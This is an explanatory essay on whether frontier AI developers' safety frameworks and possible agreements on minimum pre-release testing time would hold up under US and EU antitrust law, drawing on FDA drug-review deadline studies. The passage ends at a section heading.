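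Since 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a clause on what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires against that risk, as long as this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it was introduced. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

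OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is a good argument about some kinds of misuse, because blocking a criminal's request prevents less harm if another company's model will provide the same help. But it is a poor argument about accidents. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developer's control, releasing the second still raises the chance of at least one escape from 1% to almost 2%.

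The clause affects the safeguards OpenAI requires, but every covered model must still be tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Weaker safeguards take less time to build and test, however, so the clause could shorten the last part of the process. If a similar rule applied to days of testing, a developer that normally tested for 30 days could drop to 11 after a rival tested for ten. Because each developer would have to test for longer than its rival, the two could not keep undercutting each other until neither tested at all. But companies could still cut their testing almost to the level of the least careful one, unless they judged that doing so would add meaningfully to the overall risk.

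Anthropic's policy has changed more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic consider lowering its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) kept the main commitment, describing the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

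Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

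An appendix on competitors contains three commitments:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.
- If all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it can.
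- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments apply only when a model is "highly capable", meaning that it could replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that AI-driven research has dramatically accelerated progress. A model that is very good at hacking but meets neither condition does not trigger them.

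The commitments also do not cover the case that Anthropic gives as the reason for changing its policy. If Anthropic is level with a careless rival that is about to release a model, it has not promised to wait, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards. The two commitments to delay apply when Anthropic is ahead or its competitors are already careful, which is when it would lose least by waiting.

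The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new policy sets no conditions a model must meet before release and lets Anthropic keep pace with competitors even if a release would be unsafe. That is a fair reading of the company's commitments, but Anthropic may still choose to wait. It added a sentence saying so in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, and its pause that November went beyond what the appendix required. It has also promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

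Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some protections work for society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require Google DeepMind to keep its protections stronger than a rival's.

| Statement | Situation | What the developer has said it will do | Likely effect on testing time |
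|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A safety-minded project nears its goal first | Stop competing and help | More time for the leader |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Can shorten safeguard testing |
| Google DeepMind framework, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | Can shorten testing |
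| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close rivals are careful | Delay if needed | More time, for the most capable models only |
| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | A careless rival is level with Anthropic | No promise to delay | No protection |

None of these documents commits a developer to a set number of days of testing. A rival reading them would learn that OpenAI and Google DeepMind might relax their standards if it relaxes its own, and that Anthropic might not wait. A non-undercutting agreement is meant to lead each developer to expect that the others will keep to their standards.

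### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026 Anthropic went further than its policy. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, Favaro and Clark wrote that the company expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This is not a promise, and it depends on verification systems that do not exist yet. Still, a leading developer has publicly said that its rivals' behaviour is the main obstacle to slowing down.

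Favaro and Clark argue that a credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The parties would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to verify that everyone had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mostly change which laboratory is ahead.

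An agreement about testing before public release would be much easier to check. Everyone can see when a company launches a product, and an external evaluator knows when it received the model. A digital fingerprint could show whether the evaluator tested the same version that customers got. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was using the model internally before the testing period ended, so an agreement covering internal use would need someone inside the company to check compliance. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed in their offices could do this.

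In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

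The heads of the leading companies came closer to a common position on 12 September. Amodei published his essay on pacing that morning, and by evening Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed its general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei hoped the leading laboratories could set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the episode would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules designed to favour the companies that asked for them.

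Sacks has a point about testing, since a company can test its own model for another two weeks without anyone's permission. Altman accepted a similar point when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But a company that waits alone loses time to its competitors, while an agreement would have them share the delay.

### Cooperation that exists

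The Frontier Model Forum is the most established channel between the companies. When Felstead wrote in November 2025, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share safety information. Few details of the arrangement are public. The agreement may help a member find dangers faster, but it does not require anyone to delay a launch. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members, so even a testing standard that every member accepted would have left out several serious competitors.

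OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more directly in 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. A competitor has the skill to find flaws and is unlikely to share all the developer's blind spots. But the models were already public, as Felstead points out, so the tests could not protect users from a hurried release. If competitors ran such tests before launch, they would learn about a rival product early and, unlike independent evaluators, could profit from delaying it.

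At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments also collected promises from 16 companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could test to different standards and both keep their promises.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, is the most recent example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving it legal force. None of these accounts mentions a minimum testing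 period or a duty to wait for rivals. Independent audits could be used to check whether companies keep an agreement on testing time, but the companies would first have to agree on a standard.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be closer to such an agreement than the accord suggests. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the three had already been working together on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could write the shared testing standard that an agreement needs. It is not public whether the body will set a number of days for testing or penalise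 a member that ignores it.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Companies outside the group have reason to be wary, since the largest developers could choose tests that only they can afford. The group could answer much of this objection by publishing the standard, letting independent evaluators help write it and applying it only to models above a set level of capability. Sacks was still opposed in early December, when he called Amodei's latest proposals regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

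## Would antitrust law allow an agreement on testing time?

A non-undercutting agreement is a deal among competitors about when they will sell their products, and such deals are highly suspect under American antitrust law. No US court appears to have ruled on one between AI developers. Whether an agreement was legal would depend on how the developers designed it and how judges applied a few cases from quite different industries.

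### A hypothetical 30-day agreement

Suppose the four leading American developers, A, B, C and D, sign a contract under which none of them will release a frontier model before testing it for 30 days. C finishes a model on 3 May and had planned to launch it on 17 May. Under the contract, C must wait until 2 June, so its customers get the model 16 days later than planned.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A judge would ask whether the developers made an agreement and whether it is of a kind that courts condemn automatically. If not, the judge would ask whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

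### Is there an agreement?

A, B, C and D have an agreement because they signed a contract. If each had independently decided to test for 30 days, there would be no violation, even though all four chose the same number. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies because the facts the plaintiffs alleged showed only that the companies behaved alike.

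A lawsuit filed in September 2026 tests how little can count as an agreement under antitrust law. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies reached an agreement to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three companies endorsed it. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for rules.

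The antitrust claim looks weak so far, because endorsing an essay's general direction doesn't commit anyone to a date or a length of testing. But the companies can't ignore it, because of *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In that case, a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors to demand the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court treated that as a conspiracy even though nobody could prove they had spoken to one another. If four developers all moved to 30 days soon after one of them publicly proposed it, a plaintiff would cite this case. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, but each could point to incidents with its own models as the reason.

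### Is it an output restriction?

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification. The Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

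Agreements to limit output normally fall under the per se rule, as the Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association had limited how many football games its member universities could show on television, and two of them sued. The Court wrote that price-fixing and output limits "are ordinarily condemned as a matter of law" because they are so likely to harm competition. It declined to apply the per se rule to the association, since a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. But the association still lost under the rule of reason, because the Court found that its plan raised prices and kept viewers from watching games they wanted to see.

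A plaintiff would argue that the 30-day contract is an output limit because it keeps C's model off the market for 16 days. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to pause development after a failed test could fall under the per se rule for this reason. He adds that the notices, checks and penalties that make such an agreement work are also the evidence that it exists.

The 30-day contract is milder than a pause because it ends on a known date and a failed test at A does not stop B. It does not limit the number, capability or price of the models a developer can release. A developer that works on its next model during the wait could release as many models each year as before. The contract also has the form of a quality standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

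The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to judge an agreement by its form alone. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had pooled their songs and sold them under a single licence at one price. This was literally price-fixing, but the Court did not apply the per se rule because users needed a way to license millions of songs at once. But three years later, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*, the Court applied the rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, even though they argued that the agreement saved patients money and that judges had little experience of their industry.

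A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a plain 30-day testing standard. But a lawyer advising developer C could not promise that, and C's executives may not want to risk prison.

### Which benefits count?

Under the rule of reason, the subscribers would first have to show that the contract substantially harmed competition, for example by delaying better models. The developers would then have to show that it also benefited competition. If they did, the subscribers could reply that a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same benefit.

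The developers' real reason for an agreement is that racing makes them release dangerous models. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prevented competitive bidding by forbidding engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and careless work, making bridges and buildings less safe. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

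The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exception. The Court did not deny that bad engineering kills people, but judges consider only how an agreement affects competition, and they have no good way to weigh safer bridges against higher fees. The Court took the same approach in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it told the association to take arguments about wider social aims to Congress.

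In the hypothetical, the developers could therefore defend the agreement on the grounds that it makes models more reliable or gives customers a reason to trust them, because both can make a market work better. They probably could not defend it on the grounds that it prevents an epidemic among people who don't use their products. Felstead allows that a court might be more generous to frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market, but this would require an exception that the engineers did not get.

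### The best case for the developers

The developers' best argument would be that buyers can't see how well a model was tested, not that competition is dangerous. A hospital choosing between two models cannot tell which one its developer tested properly. If testing is expensive and buyers can't see it, careful developers can't charge more for it, and careless ones profit more. A common minimum for testing lets buyers assume a certain quality and compare models on price and performance.

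*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) supports this kind of argument. The association restricted its members' advertisements about discounts and quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, condemned the restrictions after a brief analysis. The Supreme Court voted five to four to send the case back for a fuller analysis, and the association eventually won. The majority reasoned that patients find it hard to judge dental work, so limits on misleading claims might help competition.

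Cases on technical standards also help. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". But it accepted that safety standards can benefit competition if experts write them on the merits and the procedure keeps out commercial bias. The defendants, makers of steel electrical conduit, had corrupted the procedure by recruiting new members for a fire-safety association and packing its annual meeting to vote down plastic conduit, a cheaper rival product. A testing standard written by evaluators and academics would be far easier to defend than one that four chief executives settled between themselves.

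The closest precedent for considering safety itself in an antitrust case is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The association had discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors, and argued that it was protecting patients. A federal appeals court allowed that defense only if the association could show that its concern was genuine, objectively reasonable and its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. The association did not prove all of these and lost in 1990. Other courts need not follow the decision, but AI developers might pass its test with good evidence from past incidents.

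The hardest objection to all these arguments is that the developers could publish their testing dates and let customers choose, which would restrict competition much less than a contract. The developers could reply that customers have little reason to pay for safety that mostly protects other people. This is true, and it is the main economic reason for wanting an agreement. But the reply depends on counting the benefit to outsiders, which courts have been unwilling to do.

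### How the design changes the exposure

The legal risk of the same 30-day testing period can vary widely. The ratings in this table are rough estimates for the four developers in the hypothetical.

| Design | Do the developers promise one another to wait? | Antitrust risk | Protection for testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract among the four | Yes | High | Strong if the penalty is large |
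| Each adopts a published standard on its own | No | Very low | Weak, because any of them can drop it |
| A standards body issues a certificate after 30 days | No, if they may launch without it | Low with a fair procedure | Depends on whether customers insist on it |
| Each signs a separate contract with one auditor | Not directly | Moderate | Fairly strong |
| They exchange planned launch dates | No, but the exchange may suggest a promise | Moderate to high | May shorten testing |
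| A federal statute requires 30 days | No | Almost none | Strongest |

#### Adopting a published standard

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is public, so a developer could adopt its 20 business days without consulting anyone. The antitrust risk arises if developers discuss adopting it with each other first. If one developer's chief executive emails another's to ask whether they will adopt the standard too, and the other says yes, a jury may find an agreement.

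#### A certificate

In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer sued the institute for delaying its approval of a new kind of rod for oil wells. An appeals court ruled for the institute because buyers could still use rods without its approval. A body that withheld a certificate until day 30 would be in a similar position if developers could still launch without one. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning could work this way.

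The antitrust risk rises if members punish companies that lack a certificate. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies refused to supply gas for a burner that lacked their association's seal, and the Supreme Court let the manufacturer's claim proceed. Some leading AI developers also rent out computing power, and they could face a similar claim if they refused to host a start-up's model because it had no certificate.

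#### One auditor

Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, but he warns that in a pausing scheme one company's failed test still holds back another company's products. A simple 30-day rule avoids that problem because each developer's wait depends only on its own model. However, the contracts should not depend on each other. If developer A's contract takes effect only when B, C and D have signed theirs, the auditor appears to be passing promises between competitors. Without that condition, A has to sign first and trust the others to follow.

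#### Exchanging launch dates

Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but future launch dates are among the most sensitive facts a company has. Sharing them could also shorten the testing it is meant to protect. If C tells its rivals that it will launch on 2 June, B may cut its own testing to launch on 28 May. An auditor could instead collect the dates in confidence, and once a model is out, developers can safely publish how long they tested it.

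#### A statute

If Congress requires 30 days of testing, developers who wait are obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other. They may also lobby for that law together. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying, even when it is meant to hurt competitors, since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers. Legislation is the legally safest way to get a common minimum. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that would cover testing, audits and the pace of development.

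Informal encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity. A voluntary accord with the White House would therefore not protect a side agreement on testing time from a private lawsuit.

### What could reduce the risk

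#### A business review letter

The four developers could describe their contract to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable letter would make prosecution very unlikely. But the letter states only the department's present intentions, which can change, and it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or subscribers who want to sue. Reviews can take months, though in 2020 the government promised answers within seven days on joint projects against COVID-19. This process needs no new law and would suit a narrow testing agreement, because the department could limit its approval to the exact terms.

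#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Under this 1984 law, which Congress extended in 1993, courts must judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture also limit the damages they might owe. Suppose a court decided that C's 16-day delay had cost ten million subscribers $2 each, or $20 million. Antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their loss, here $60 million, and could collect all of it from a single developer. If the developers had notified the government of a qualifying venture, the plaintiffs would receive $20 million.

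The developers could use the Act to design dangerous-capability tests together. Felstead notes that the Act expressly excludes output restrictions, so they could not use it for the 30-day wait if a court saw the wait as one. He suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a transparent process with a time limit. The Act also protects organisations that write standards, but not the companies that take part in those organisations.

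#### New guidelines

From 2000 to December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They included a "safety zone" for ventures whose members together held no more than 20% of a market. Four leading AI developers would almost certainly have exceeded that share. New guidelines could address testing agreements directly and explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason. They would reassure companies worried about being sued by the government, but judges would not have to follow them.

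#### An exemption by Congress

Only Congress can stop private antitrust lawsuits as well. Felstead's model for such a law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. An equivalent for AI would let one AI company warn another about a dangerous capability, but it would not let them agree to wait 30 days before deployment unless Congress added a provision for it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect companies that work together against AI security risks.

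*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one stage in 2026 secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. By September the idea had powerful opponents, including Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws so they could collaborate.

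Amodei had asked that month for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would help the companies discuss a testing standard, but a contract to delay releases goes well beyond conversation. The companies also seem to have asked Congress and regulators for more than he described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

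### The 2026 inquiry

In the first half of 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors. Felstead reported in June that several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They have to divide their attention between AI safety and other subjects, such as pricing algorithms.

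The guidelines had apparently not come out by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of AI capabilities need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of them wanted an exemption from Congress, but most thought guidance would help. One expert called a business review letter "well suited to the issue". Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition, given the engineers' case, and feared that doing so would lead them to consider every other fashionable social goal. A third thought existing law would already allow a standards body. The experts are anonymous and chose how much to explain their views, so their answers are little more than a guide to professional opinion.

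Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines as a commissioner in 2024, which suggests that he sees some value in them. But on 15 September 2026 he said, as a personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

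### European law

The 30-day contract would also have to comply with EU law if the developers sold their models in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Article 101(3) allows such an agreement if it meets four conditions, which the developers would have to prove:

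- The agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress. Better testing plausibly does.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Subscribers would get safer models, though later.
- The restriction is indispensable. The developers would have to show why published dates or a voluntary certificate would not be enough.
- Competition survives. The developers would still compete on price and performance.

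The second condition may make it easier to count safety benefits than American law does. Under guidelines from 2023, the European Commission can count benefits to society as a whole if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the product's customers. An epidemic would threaten the developers' customers along with everyone else, so the developers could argue that preventing one benefits those customers. They would need evidence that 30 days of testing makes a difference, and no developer has published any.

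In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine a range of proposals for cooperation. They take the legal risk seriously but think that companies can reduce it by designing their cooperation carefully, and that Europe therefore does not have to choose between competition and safety.

The agreement should leave its members free to do better than the standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. If A, B, C and D agreed to test for exactly 30 days, they would make the same mistake, because a developer could no longer win customers by testing for 60.

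### Is antitrust an excuse?

Some lawyers think developers already have plenty of room to work together on safety. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more of this work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Altman has also remarked that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Both are right about many of the measures that protect testing time, since no antitrust rule stops a developer from giving METR a month with its model or publishing the dates.

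Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A company can gain from asking for permission it does not expect to get, because it appears responsible and can blame someone else when it launches early. Developers could answer this suspicion by asking for a business review of a specific testing agreement, which would require little of them. A refusal would show that the antitrust obstacle is real.

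The lawsuit of September 2026 is the best evidence that the fear has some basis. The subscribers sued less than a week after Amodei published his essay and the heads of three rival developers endorsed it. Even a weak case costs money and forces companies to hand over internal documents. The legal risk of a binding promise to wait is serious enough to explain why careful lawyers would advise against signing one.

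Companies could use an exemption to collude. If A, B, C and D may lawfully meet to discuss testing time, they could use the same meetings to coordinate their launch dates, keep selling older models at full price for longer, or extend the testing period to 60 days just as a start-up is about to overtake them. They could also require tests that cost $20 million, which they could easily afford but a small rival could not. Madhavi Singh raised a similar concern about Project Glasswing, the group of companies to which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos so that they could repair critical software, warning that it could become a front for a cartel without oversight.

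In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the equipment that would have cleaned up their exhausts. The programme was supposed to serve public health, but the government alleged that the companies had used it to avoid competing to clean up first. They settled without admitting the allegations.

A narrow exemption could guard against most of these risks. It could cover only a minimum testing period, let outside experts write the tests, require a government lawyer to attend the developers' meetings, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. Prices, launch dates and product plans would stay under ordinary antitrust law. But drafting this exemption would involve much of the work of writing a testing law, which would also bind developers that refused to join the agreement.

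## What deadlines did to drug safety review

A testing law could set a minimum time for the developer to test and a maximum time for the reviewer to decide. The United States has had time limits for drug reviewers since 1992, and researchers have studied whether drugs approved just before a deadline are less safe.

### Trials first, then a review with a target date

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it on people. These trials typically last five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs tested never win approval, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). The company then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. FDA staff decide whether to approve the drug and, if so, at what dose, for which patients and with what warnings on the label.

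Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for its reviews, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target dates apply only to the FDA's review. At first the target was 12 months after submission for an ordinary drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that significantly improves on existing treatments. After 1997 the target for ordinary drugs fell to ten months.

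No law obliges the FDA to meet these dates, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out in March 2008. But Congress must periodically renew the fee programme, and the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it kept missing its targets. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

The target limits how long the FDA's review should take but sets no minimum, so the agency may approve a drug after four months. The target also does not lengthen a company's trials. If the agency misses the date, the company still has to wait for a decision before it can sell the drug.

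### More safety problems near the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before the target date with drugs it had approved at other times. After going on sale, 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others were withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug label.

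The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". He put his data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected rates of 15% for 88 drugs approved just before deadlines and 5% for 226 others. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three. The new rates amount to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying even three or four would change the result noticeably.

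In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month target, the chance that a drug still under review would win approval was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the target existed, approvals in month six had been unusually rare. For ordinary drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the 12-month target and in month ten under the ten-month target, although the drop after month ten was not statistically significant. The shift in the peak is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

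Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the others. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 3.27 would turn a 5% chance into about 15%. The margins of error are very wide, as the published standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs therefore seem to have been riskier, but how much riskier is very uncertain.

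### Hurried reviews or harder drugs?

The reviewers' incentives make hurried reviewing a plausible explanation. In month 11 of a 12-month review, the FDA can still meet its target by finishing quickly. In month 13 it has already missed the target and gains much less by hurrying. A missed date is also obvious immediately, whereas a dangerous side effect may take years to discover.

The end of a review also matters for safety, because the FDA then settles the wording of the label and may consult an advisory committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time for this work. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs once the agency had deadlines. They were less sure that drugs approved just before the deadline were especially likely to miss committee review,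 since only one of their two statistical models showed a significant difference. They did not directly test whether missing committee review caused the later safety problems.

Another possible explanation is that risky drugs take longer to review. If the FDA approves straightforward applications early and keeps asking questions about the worrying ones, the drugs approved near the deadline will have more problems even if nobody hurries. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same point in the review before 1992, and still found more problems among the near-deadline drugs. This comparison is useful because a long review in the 1980s presumably also meant a difficult drug. But medicine and safety monitoring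 changed between the two periods, and no study of this kind can rule out every hidden difference.

Approvals can also bunch up before a deadline because reviewers who have ten months may leave an easy decision until the tenth. The 2012 estimates partly fit this explanation, since the approval rate for ordinary drugs was zero in months eight and nine under the ten-month target. The deadline may therefore have lengthened the review for some drugs. Bunching shows that the deadline changed when the FDA decided, but only the safety figures suggest that the agency rushed some decisions.

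FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute those safety figures in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious differences between drugs. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarised a later FDA study of more than 200 drugs. Eleven had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new black box warnings, but closeness to the target date predicted neither. With only 11 withdrawals, though, the study could easily have missed a substantial difference. The researchers concluded that such problems might not be avoidable with current review methods, but the lack of a link is not enough to support that claim.

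Medical researchers have since found safety problems about 1.9 times as often among treatments approved near the deadline. They found such problems less than half as often among treatments that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. Some applications raise few questions, so a quick review can still be careful. The link between deadlines and safety problems is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and differences between the drugs may explain part of it.

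### Informal deadlines

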